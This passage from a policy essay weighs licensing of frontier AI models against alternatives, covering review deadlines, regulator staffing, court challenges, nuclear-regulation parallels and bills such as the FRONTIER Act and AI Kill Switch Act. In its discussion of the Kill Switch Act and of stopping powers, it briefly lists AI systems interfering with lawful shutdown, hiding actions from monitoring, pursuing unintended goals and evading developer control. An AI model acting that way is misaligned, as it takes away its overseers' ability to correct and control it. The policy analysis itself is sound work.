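| American AI Security Act (bill) | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Developer may release |
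| OpenAI's blueprint | A period set by statute, length not given | Developer may release |
| GPT-5.6 in practice | About a month of government access, then 13 days of limited preview | OpenAI waited for approval |

The White House postponed a signing ceremony over fears for American competitiveness, then cut the period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Ninety days would have been longer than any interval in the table of releases.

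Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Act, has the shortest review period. Developers would have to give the NSA a model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. A developer that didn't could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could only offer guidance, and release would not depend on the agency finishing its tests. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing, and notes that the bill has no rule for tests that run past the 21 days.

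In June 2026, OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law that would require the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate the most capable models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through the blueprint line by line and points out that the centre could recommend changes but not block anything.

### How many reviews would a regulator have at once?

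Suppose six developers each release six models a year, as OpenAI has been doing. That makes 36 reviews a year. The average number in progress at any moment is

reviews per year × length of a review in years

| Length of each review | Average number in progress |
|---|---|
| 13 days | 1.3 |
| 30 days | 3 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 9 |
| 12 months | 36 |
| 18 months | 54 |

An agency could plausibly staff three reviews at once. Staffing fifty-four would require an organisation far larger than any government's present AI testing body, and most of the specialists it would need now work for the companies under review.

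A regulator staffed for the average number of applications would fall behind when several arrived close together. Three teams, each taking 30 days per model, could finish 36.5 reviews a year, barely more than the regulator receives, so any cluster of applications would leave a backlog for months, and clusters are normal. If Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had each needed a 30-day review, all three reviews would have been running in the last week of August, and those models came from just two companies. The regulator therefore needs to pay for teams that will sometimes be idle. If applications arrived at random, the average wait for a review to begin would be about a week with four teams and about two days with five.

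Khan thinks funding would limit reviews less than the difficulty of hiring experts, whom AI companies can pay more, and of setting up classified computers for the tests. She reads a House draft as implying about $100 million a year for the testing centre, or $2.8 million for each of the 36 reviews. The centre's present $10 million would come to about $280,000 each.

Requiring permission before internal use as well as before release would double the number of reviews if each model needed one at both stages. Requiring approval before training would add fewer. At Belfield's rate of one or two frontier runs per company per year, six companies would start at most 12 runs a year. If each review took 60 days, the regulator would have about two in progress at a time. Developers also plan runs months ahead and could apply while still buying chips. Review speed is therefore mainly a problem at release.

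Reviews can overlap, so a longer wait need not reduce the number of releases. If every model waits 30 days, the public still gets six models a year from each developer, each a month late. An 18-month wait would not reduce that number either if the regulator had enough staff, but every model would be badly out of date when it was released. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a competitor outside the law could match the model by then with about a fifth of the computing. After a 30-day wait, the saving would be only about 9%.

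### Ways to shorten the wait

The regulator could review each family of models once, then only briefly check later versions. If each developer's six yearly releases needed two full reviews of 30 days and four checks of 10 days, the average number in progress across six developers would fall from 3 to 1.6. OpenAI's blueprint is consistent with this approach, since it calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation.

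Nuclear regulators also use standardisation to shorten reviews. The 2025 order directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve small reactors in bulk, using standard applications. But the twentieth reactor of a standard design is supposed to be a copy of the first, which isn't true of two AI models with nearly the same name. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, yet a regulator that went by the version number would have given it only the shorter review. That review would need to cover the model's behaviour as well as its dangerous abilities. Even at the NRC, standard changes save a limited amount of time. The target for adopting certain standard amendments to a plant's operating limits through a streamlined route is seven months, compared with twelve for most other amendments.

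A second option is to do most of the review while the model is still in training. The NRC did some of this for TerraPower. According to the NRC, early discussions let its staff learn about the new technology, and they reviewed 13 of the company's technical reports at the same time as the application. An AI regulator could read the safety case for training and test saved model states as they appear. If it could do 20 days of a 30-day review before the model was finished, the release would wait only 10 days.

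The regulator would have at least as much work, and might have more, because some runs never lead to a product. Late post-training could also make the early results useless. Officials who have spent six months helping a developer improve its safety case may find it hard to reject. TerraPower's years of early contact with its regulator raise the same worry. A separate team could make the final decision, but it would need time to catch up.

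Standing licences would save the most time. The regulator would approve a company's procedures and set limits on its models' capabilities, and the company could then release any model within those limits without further approval. The 2025 order directs the NRC to consider similar "general licenses" for small reactors or their components. If the regulator spent 60 days a year examining each of six licensed developers, it would have one examination in progress on average, however many models they released.

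A company with good procedures can still produce a bad model, and the regulator would find out at the same time as the public. That risk is tolerable for an online service whose abilities are far below every limit. But relying on the company's procedures is a poor way to approve the release of weights, or a model so close to a limit that a small testing error can determine whether the licence covers it.

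Under staged access, the developer gives the model to a few customers during the review, and to more if nothing goes wrong. The June order's early release to "trusted partners" is a version of this. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and local utilities, may also get such models. If a model is good at finding software flaws, staged access also lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tool.

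However, a small preview is weak evidence about rare failures. If a model does something seriously harmful once in ten million conversations, and the first customers have a million conversations with it, there is only about a 10% chance that anyone will see the failure. Companies chosen for being trustworthy also won't try what a criminal would. Early access to the best model is worth a lot of money, so officials who help pick the customers can use it to reward their friends. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies outside the voluntary scheme may also be at a disadvantage in becoming trusted partners. A licensing law could reduce the risk of favoritism by setting public selection criteria and a maximum length for the preview.

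These methods work best together. A regulator could follow a model through training, spend ten days on final tests, then allow a month of limited access before deciding on full release. Customers who most need the model would wait less than under a plain 30-day review, and the regulator would have longer to examine it.

### What should happen when time runs out?

All the American bills and proposals in the table of review periods let the developer go ahead if the government is late. OpenAI's blueprint says developers should be able to deploy "without penalty" if the evaluators lack the staff, equipment or time to finish.

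There is a decent argument for approving a model by default if the regulator misses its deadline. A regulator with no deadline can refuse a model by never answering, without giving reasons a court could examine. An administration could also use silence to punish a company it dislikes. Approval by default gives officials a strong reason to finish on time.

Khan objects that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". The deadline has no effect when the regulator has plenty of staff, and it lets models through unexamined when the regulator is overloaded. Suppose each of three teams takes 30 days per review, and the law allows 60 days including an extension. If six applications arrive together, the teams can finish three by day 30 and the other three by day 60. But if each review takes 40 days because the models are more complicated, the second three won't be finished until day 80, and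 those three models are released without a completed review. The most unusual models would be the most likely to escape review, since they take longest to understand.

A government shutdown could lead to default approval of every model under review. The US government went without funding for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. The NRC posted a notice that it was shut except for exempted work, such as critical safety activities and progress on the 2025 order. If AI reviews had a 30-day limit with approval by default, a shutdown of that length would have let through any model whose review had just begun, unless the law stopped the clock or exempted the reviewers.

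Nuclear and offshore regulators face deadlines that put pressure on them without granting automatic approval if they are late. The 2025 order sets deadlines for the NRC and caps the hourly fees it can charge applicants, so a slow review costs the agency money, but the applicant still can't build. The order also blames hourly fees for encouraging long reviews. If the Australian offshore regulator can't decide within its 90 or 30 days, it has to tell the operator and propose a timetable, and the platform still needs an accepted safety case. For AI, Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic approval.

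An AI law could combine these. The regulator would lose its fee for a late review and have to explain the delay in writing. After a second missed deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision. In the meantime, the developer could serve a limited group of customers if the model had passed automated tests for the worst dangers. The deadline would be paused if the developer was slow to answer questions, as it is for nuclear applicants, because otherwise a company could win approval by stalling. A hostile administration could still delay reviews deliberately, but for published weights or a model near a dangerous threshold, a few weeks of unfair delay is a smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous model.

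### Do the gates not fit, or are the releases too fast?

Critics of licensing can argue that companies replace AI models too quickly for long reviews. An American reactor's first operating licence runs for 40 years, so an 18-month review takes up less than 4% of that time. If a company replaces a model after 61 days, a 30-day review would last about half as long as the model's time as the company's newest product. To match the reactor's proportion, the review would have to last about two days. Older models do stay on sale after their successors arrive, which weakens the comparison, but software customers still lose more from each month of waiting than a reactor's customers do. On this view, licensing suits industries that build slowly and rarely, and an AI regulator will end up either blocking useful products or approving them without examining them.

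Supporters of licensing draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They argue that developers release models every two months because their rivals do, not because the technology requires it, and that the developers' pauses in 2026 showed that the pace can change. A 30-day review is shorter than some of those pauses, and it would apply to every competitor under the same law. If a model takes longer than that to check, the supporters say, its developer should wait, just as an airline may not fly an uncertified aircraft on the grounds that the next one is nearly ready.

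Critics who say reviews can't keep pace with releases are right about an 18-month review of every release. The regulator would be judging models that had long since been surpassed, and nobody has offered to fund the work. The critics are much less convincing about a review of 30 to 60 days. Four or five teams could handle 30-day reviews, and seven or eight could handle 60-day reviews. Companies have absorbed delays of that length in their own release schedules.

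It is less clear whether 30 days is enough to find anything. Thousands of hours of testing before launch did not prevent the bypass that took Fable 5 offline, and another month of the same testing might not have found it. That is a reason to spend much of the waiting period giving real customers limited access while the regulator monitors, and to let the length of that stage depend on what they find.

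## Could a licensing authority refuse, and would its decisions be sound?

Four or five teams could keep up with 30-day reviews of new models, but fast reviews do little good if the regulator never refuses a model. To refuse one, its staff have to find the flaw in an argument written by people who know the model far better than they do. The regulator then has to defend its decision against a company that can afford very good lawyers.

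### Staff who can challenge a developer

The NRC had 2,477 employees in June 2026, according to a count by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cited in an opinion piece, Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). The NRC's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 is $892.3 million, according to American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026), or about $360,000 for each of those employees. The table applies that cost per person to the budgets of the American and British AI testing bodies.

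| Body | Yearly budget | Staff it would pay for at $360,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | $892.3 million | 2,477 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | About 220 |
| US testing centre for AI | $10 million | About 28 |

The AI staff figures in the last column are unofficial estimates, and testers also need expensive computing, which leaves less money for salaries. An AI regulator would not need as many staff as the NRC, which also inspects every operating reactor in the country. But 28 people would not quite fill five review teams of six, leaving nobody to write rules, inspect companies or defend a refusal in court.

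A bigger budget would not be enough, because AI companies would still pay experts more. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, thinks that contractors could help, but that a licensing body would eventually need its own specialists and its own computing power to test the safeguards it requires. Governments also hire slowly. According to FEDweek, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hiring process has eight steps and takes 148 days on average. OpenAI could release two more models in that time. A licensing law could let the regulator bypass the usual civil service hiring process and pay more. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a provision of this kind in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation.

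Staff numbers are also a poor measure of experience. In May 2026, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. He said the most experienced people were leaving and "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows" (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*).

Freedom Bunker's piece defends the smaller NRC. Nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations, hiring has since overtaken departures, and most of the people GAO asked were not worried about safety or delays. In 2010 the NRC had about 4,000 employees and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia. Crowell agrees that reviews have become faster, but says this is because the NRC has been handling applications more or less one at a time (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE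 Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). He expects it to be harder to review several applications at once for different technologies. An AI regulator would have to do that from its first month, with staff who had never done the job.

### Capture and money already spent

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on a company for the information they use to judge it, hope to work there later, or hear from it far more often than from its critics. All of this could easily happen in frontier AI, where the regulator would depend on the same few companies for evidence and recruits.

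The way a regulator divides its work can improve or weaken its decisions. In 2026 the NRC began merging its licensing and inspection teams so that one group follows a project from the start, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). This should improve coordination, but an inspector who helped approve a plant may be slow to report that approving it was a mistake. An AI regulator could keep the two jobs separate and have a second team argue against each approval, as OpenAI's guidelines require for its own training runs.

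As at Hinkley Point C, an early gate spares the regulator some of the pressure that comes from money already spent. If the regulator refuses the 100-day run in the earlier example before it starts, the developer loses its plans and perhaps a deposit on chips. If the regulator refuses the release after the run, the developer has wasted $480 million on computing. It could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars fighting the decision, several times the US testing centre's budget. Its investors and customers would take its side, and so might a president who wants to stay ahead of China. The people whom the model might have harmed are unlikely to lobby for the refusal, because they don't know that they are the ones at risk.

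### Would a refusal survive in court?

In the United States, a developer could claim that a licensing law violates its freedom of speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the law would probably survive. Their main precedent concerns an academic named Bernstein, who in the 1990s needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. As they read the case, the courts treated source code that people can read and discuss as speech, but not object code, which only instructs a machine. On that reasoning, the Constitution probably protects the training algorithms that engineers write, but not a model's weights, since nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea.

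The Bernstein ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher also expect judges to protect text that people write with a model's help, so a developer might argue that blocking the model silences its users. Even then, they say, the government may require a licence for protected speech if the system has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal;
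- prompt decisions;
- review by a court;
- a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

The last safeguard is hard to reconcile with a system built on safety cases, in which the company has to persuade the regulator. A law could perhaps combine the two by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the regulator to justify a refusal in court. But a regulator that refused because it could not tell whether a model was safe might lose the case, and that may be the most common reason to refuse a frontier model.

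The regulator would not need these safeguards if judges found the licensing rules content-neutral, meaning they do not single out particular topics or views. The government would then only have to show that the rules are substantially related to an important interest. Courts have often accepted this standard for software because they focused on what the software did. For example, one court upheld the indictment of an engineer for illegally exporting a program that simulated nuclear reactions.

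A rule that a model must not explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to call neutral, so it would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test that few laws pass. Mark and Scher think this rule could pass. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more sceptical about loss of control, the danger that most worries supporters of early licensing.

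Secrecy for AI research would be much harder to defend in court than licences for models. To stop someone publishing, the government generally has to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to do so in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a district court did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The court knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and the break-ins of 2026 were far less destructive. A licensing law would therefore be easier to defend if it did not restrict research papers.

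### What Congress would have to write

The regulator would also need clear authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied against the Environmental Protection Agency in 2022, an agency cannot rely on vague wording in an old statute to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

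The Institute for Law & AI looked for existing powers that could support licensing and concluded that a full system would almost certainly need new legislation. The Defense Production Act comes closest to supporting one. The government has used it to demand information about training runs, and could in theory use it to allocate scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, though no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. The Act also lets companies make government-approved agreements, including on the pace of training, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over those agreements.

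Mark and Scher consider the Act a risky basis for restrictions because Congress meant it to increase supplies. The Institute for Law & AI finds that objection weak, at least when the government only wants information. Its survey describes the Act as it stood before the September 2025 expiry date, so whether the government can still use it depends on what Congress has renewed.

Export controls, which the government used against Fable 5, are stronger, but they generally do not apply to software that a company makes freely available to everyone. The government could therefore restrict a model that its developer can switch off, but probably couldn't use the same rules to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, even though nobody can undo that.

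Even under a new statute, the agency would have to write detailed rules. Mark and Scher say White House review of an important rule can take 90 days before publication and another 90 at the end, with 30 to 60 days for public comment in between. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and reply to comments. They say approval to collect information from companies can take 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these requirements. An exemption would let the agency change a threshold before it went out of date, but outsiders would lose the chance to object first. Congress could instead let urgent changes take effect at once and require public comment afterwards.

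A company with a licence would usually be entitled to notice and a hearing before losing it. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. Officials may act before holding a hearing in an emergency, as when they seize diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a dangerous model.

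A developer without a licence has a weaker claim, but its spending could create a legally protected expectation. Mark and Scher therefore advise Congress to state exactly when any entitlement begins and to make licences lapse unless renewed. They leave open whether the government might have to compensate a developer whose model it blocks. If so, refusing early would also cost taxpayers much less than refusing late.

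### Too much power for one body?

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts that AI needs some regulation but rejects licensing. He argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for any single body to grasp. He also expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on a licensing body. And he thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology that the whole economy will use.

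A law could partly answer the first objection by covering only a few severe harms and borrowing experts on each. The NSA has experts on cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy has nuclear weapons specialists and some of the government's most powerful computers. This works less well for dangers that nobody has listed. It also does little about the concentration of power, since a few officials would still decide whether a company may sell a product worth billions.

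The Center for American Progress also worries about this power, though it wants Congress to regulate frontier models. In its hypothetical examples, an administration could secretly give the newest model to the Republican National Committee before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. A president could hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested, or demand political changes to a model's answers in return for permission. The think tank criticizes President Trump, but it would deny this power to any president. It would allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

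| Safeguard | What it makes harder | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Changing the standard for an unpopular company | Developers may train their models for the test |
| Written reasons | Refusing on grounds outside the law | The reasons may show others how to misuse the model |
| Deadlines | Blocking a model by never answering | The strangest models take longest to understand |
| Hearing before a licence is withdrawn | Acting on an error that the company could have corrected | Emergencies can't wait |
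| Appeal to a court | Favouritism and decisions beyond the statute | The case may outlast the model's commercial life |
| Congressional override | Keeping a restriction that has little support | Legislators would be judging one company's product |

Some of these difficulties are manageable. The regulator could publish the standard but keep the test questions secret. It could give a judge its full reasons and publish a redacted version. The law could also set a short timetable for appeals.

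Appeals matter even if every official is honest, because most refusals could be mistakes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that the regulator refuses 4 of those 5 but also refuses one in ten of the harmless ones. It would refuse 13 or 14 models, and about 70% of them would be harmless. If a second round of testing cut the wrongful refusals to one in fifty harmless models, that share would fall to about a third. Without appeals, the regulator would have trouble noticing its wrongful refusals, because nobody sees how a refused model would have behaved, whereas a dangerous model that it approves may cause a scandal. Officials who fear blame for a disaster therefore have a reason to be too cautious, even if commercial pressure gives others a reason to be too lenient.

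### How an established gate can weaken

Even a licensing system that has existed for decades can change quickly. Guerra and Khlaaf describe how the American government has loosened nuclear regulation since 2025, partly to supply electricity to AI companies that want 5 to 50 extra gigawatts by 2028. In February 2025 a presidential order put previously independent agencies, including the NRC, under White House supervision. The May 2025 order that set the 18-month limit on reviews also told the NRC to reconsider two principles of radiation safety: the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no completely safe level, and the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

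The changes have continued:

- In March 2026 the NRC approved a new optional route to a reactor licence. It left out a proposed duty to keep the public's dose from a plant's releases as low as reasonably achievable and said that its general radiation rules were sufficient (K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)).
- In October it finalised a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense.
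- On 3 November it published stricter deadlines for hearings in which people contest a licence, and reduced what the parties must disclose (National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026)).
- On 17 November it published a rule limiting its independent committee of reactor safety experts to the reviews that statute requires (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026)). The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

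The Departments of Energy and Defense can authorise reactors on federal land, including for AI data centres, with no direct role for the NRC, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. An AI licensing law would need to specify whether a developer could similarly avoid licensing by working for the military.

Supporters of the reforms say the old system did harm by preventing useful reactors. The May 2025 order notes that the government authorised construction of 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, and that only two new ones have entered commercial operation since (POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026)). The head of Constellation, the largest American operator, complained of wasting time on "silly questions". Critics of the radiation rules argue that the evidence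 of harm from very low doses is weak and that cells can repair some of the damage. It also makes sense not to repeat a fuel test that another department has already done properly. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, promises there will be no rubber-stamping.

Regulation only partly explains why more reactors weren't built, since nuclear plants have also struggled to compete with cheap natural gas. On radiation, Guerra and Khlaaf reply that international scientific bodies have considered the objections to the existing model and kept it, and that the order offers no tested replacement. They may overstate AI companies' role, because nuclear executives also wanted faster licensing and stood beside the president when he signed the order. No one has shown that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor under the new rules. But the people who decide how much radiation risk is acceptable are now under more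 political pressure, and AI developers would probably press at least as hard over licences for their own models.

Public comment has led the NRC to soften some of the changes. The agency dropped a plan to limit which non-lawyers may represent objectors. It also added a clause to the data rule confirming that safety standards stay the same, after critics including the Union of Concerned Scientists objected (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

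Safeguards in statute have lasted better than those in the NRC's own rules. Congress created the reactor safety committee by statute in 1957, so the president could order the NRC to cut it to its legal minimum but could not abolish it. The committee reviewed safety research and licence renewals under NRC rules, and the NRC is removing those reviews by changing the rules. An AI regulator's power to refuse a licence, its duty to give reasons and the right of appeal would therefore be safest in statute, while details such as test questions and compute thresholds could stay in rules that are easier to update.

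## What are the alternatives to prior permission?

Most opponents of licensing still want some rules for frontier AI. They would let companies train and release models without waiting for approval, but would put duties on developers or give someone the power to intervene. This would avoid delaying developers of safe models, but a dangerous model would be stopped only if someone noticed the danger in time and was able to act.

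### Regulating the company instead of the model

To license models, a regulator must define what counts as a model and how much change makes it a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid this by regulating the largest developers rather than their models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The duties could cover everything the company does with advanced AI, including how it protects its algorithms, vets its staff and uses models internally.

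They compare AI companies with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself, rather than approving each product as they do with medicines, because a bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later. AI services are more like the bank's products, because developers keep changing them and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

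This approach works well with constant updates because nobody would have to decide whether a change had created a new model. The company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial extra risk of severe harm. In the earlier example of eight changes in a month, the company could leave the friendlier fine-tuning for its next report, but would probably have to disclose e-mail access at once.

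A company-wide duty could also cover dangers that no single model poses. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that contains some. A reviewer might approve each model separately, but the two could be dangerous together.

Supporters of licensing can accept most of this, but they would point out that the company still has to judge which decisions are "major", which is much like judging which changes are material. If it judges wrongly, the update reaches customers before anyone outside the company has looked at it. Regulating companies also doesn't settle whether they should need permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, and the options they describe range from simple disclosure to oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's. Representative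 Jayapal's AI charters would combine company regulation with prior permission.

A company might try to avoid the $1 billion trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could handle this, because banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from developers that really are small.

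### A power to stop a model, with no duty to ask

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill. It builds on a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the process for stopping a model would work like this:

1. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
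2. If evaluators find an "imminent enumerated risk", they must tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.
3. The department can then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.
4. The government can block the model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control.

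No federal agency other than Commerce could suspend a model, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that Commerce could act only through the court. This would seem to rule out another directive like the one that took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that, but the court hearing is also the best argument for the bill, because a company could answer the government's evidence before a judge and an administration could not quietly hold back a model for political reasons.

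Supporters of licensing would object that the government has to prove the danger. As reported, the threshold sets the size of the harm but not how likely it must be. If officials believed a model had a one in ten chance of enabling a $5 billion cyberattack, it is unclear whether they could stop it. If they couldn't tell whether the model was dangerous, they would almost certainly lose, whereas a licensing authority could withhold permission until the developer produced better evidence.

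Anthropic's June framework offered lawmakers stronger options. Under one, an agency could seek to stop a developer from releasing further models for not completing a required independent evaluation, without having to prove that any model was dangerous. This comes close to requiring prior permission. The framework also treated automated AI research as a separate risk, but such research is not among the reported grounds for blocking a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

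The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model before holding a hearing. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could get a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

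The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers, but only after an incident outside testing. The incidents listed in the U.S. House of Representatives text include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Parts of the list are broad. Read literally, the text on unintended goals could cover a shopping assistant's decision to buy something its owner never wanted.

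The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. A missed deadline would therefore favour the government, whereas under the bills that set deadlines for reviewing models before release, it favours the developer.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
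|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security |
| What the government must find | Foreseeable, imminent risk of very large harm | Present or impending risk of similar harm | A listed incident has already happened |
| What it can stop | Release or use | Development, release or internal use | A system already on offer |

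Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, makes the commercial case for such powers in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Customers may trust AI with more important work if they know someone can shut it down. Supporters of licensing would want these powers too, but a shutdown doesn't help once a developer has published the weights, or if nobody sees the danger until after the harm has occurred.

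Lawmakers are still divided over who should hold this power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants his bill passed before the present Congress ends in January. Three senators were close to proposing another bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which cites Punchbowl. Anthropic reportedly objected to giving Commerce ongoing power to seek injunctions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act in the House and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

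### Published safety plans and private auditors

California, New York and Illinois have laws built around published safety plans, and CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and can face fines if it breaks its own commitments. The law also protects employees who report violations or serious dangers.

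Such laws cost little to administer, and they make it harder for a company to quietly drop a promise when competition gets tougher. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. This overlap helps explain why the industry could accept the law, but it also limits how much the law can change what companies do. Each company sets most of its own standard, so a developer could fully follow a weak plan and still release a dangerous model.

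Private auditors could judge whether the plan is good enough. The FRONTIER Act would require such audits of developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A licensed auditor would have continuing access to the company and would assess whether the company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If new information overturned an earlier favourable assessment, the auditor would have to report this within seven days.

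Private firms can hire faster than the government, and several competing auditors might find problems that a single agency would miss. But a company that chooses its own auditor may choose a lenient one. In its framework, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high.

The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives would instead require Commerce to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the auditor had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an auditor only for wilful misconduct, so a careless auditor could lose its licence but would not have to compensate them.

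Auditors could do much of the technical work for a public regulator, so supporters of licensing have little reason to oppose them. Supporters object to relying on audits without licensing, because a developer could then release a model before its auditor had finished, or despite a bad report, unless the government issued an emergency order.

### Liability and insurance

Under a liability rule, a developer would pay for the harm its models cause. The government would not have to predict which models are dangerous, and the developer would have a reason to take precautions that only its own engineers know about. A company that cares only about money will buy a precaution costing *c* if

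c < Δp × the smaller of H and W

where Δp is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *H* is the harm, and *W* is the most the company could pay.

Suppose a developer is liable for accidents but can pay at most $200 billion, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. If the accident would cause $10 billion of harm, the precaution is worth $10 million a year to both the developer and society. If the accident would cause $2 trillion of harm, the precaution is worth $2 billion a year to society but only $200 million to the developer, which would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of the bill. Liability therefore works reasonably well for ordinary accidents but badly for the disasters that licensing is meant to prevent.

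Compulsory insurance would help a little. The developer would have to pay a premium in advance, and the insurer would want to inspect the developer's precautions before setting the price. But insurers have limited funds too, and they have no history of AI disasters to base premiums on. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, but they still need a licence. The Act also caps what the industry must pay after an accident, now at around $16 billion.

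Victims would also have to show that a particular model contributed to the harm, which could be hard if an attacker had used several. Even if a court ordered compensation for victims' families, the money could not undo any deaths.

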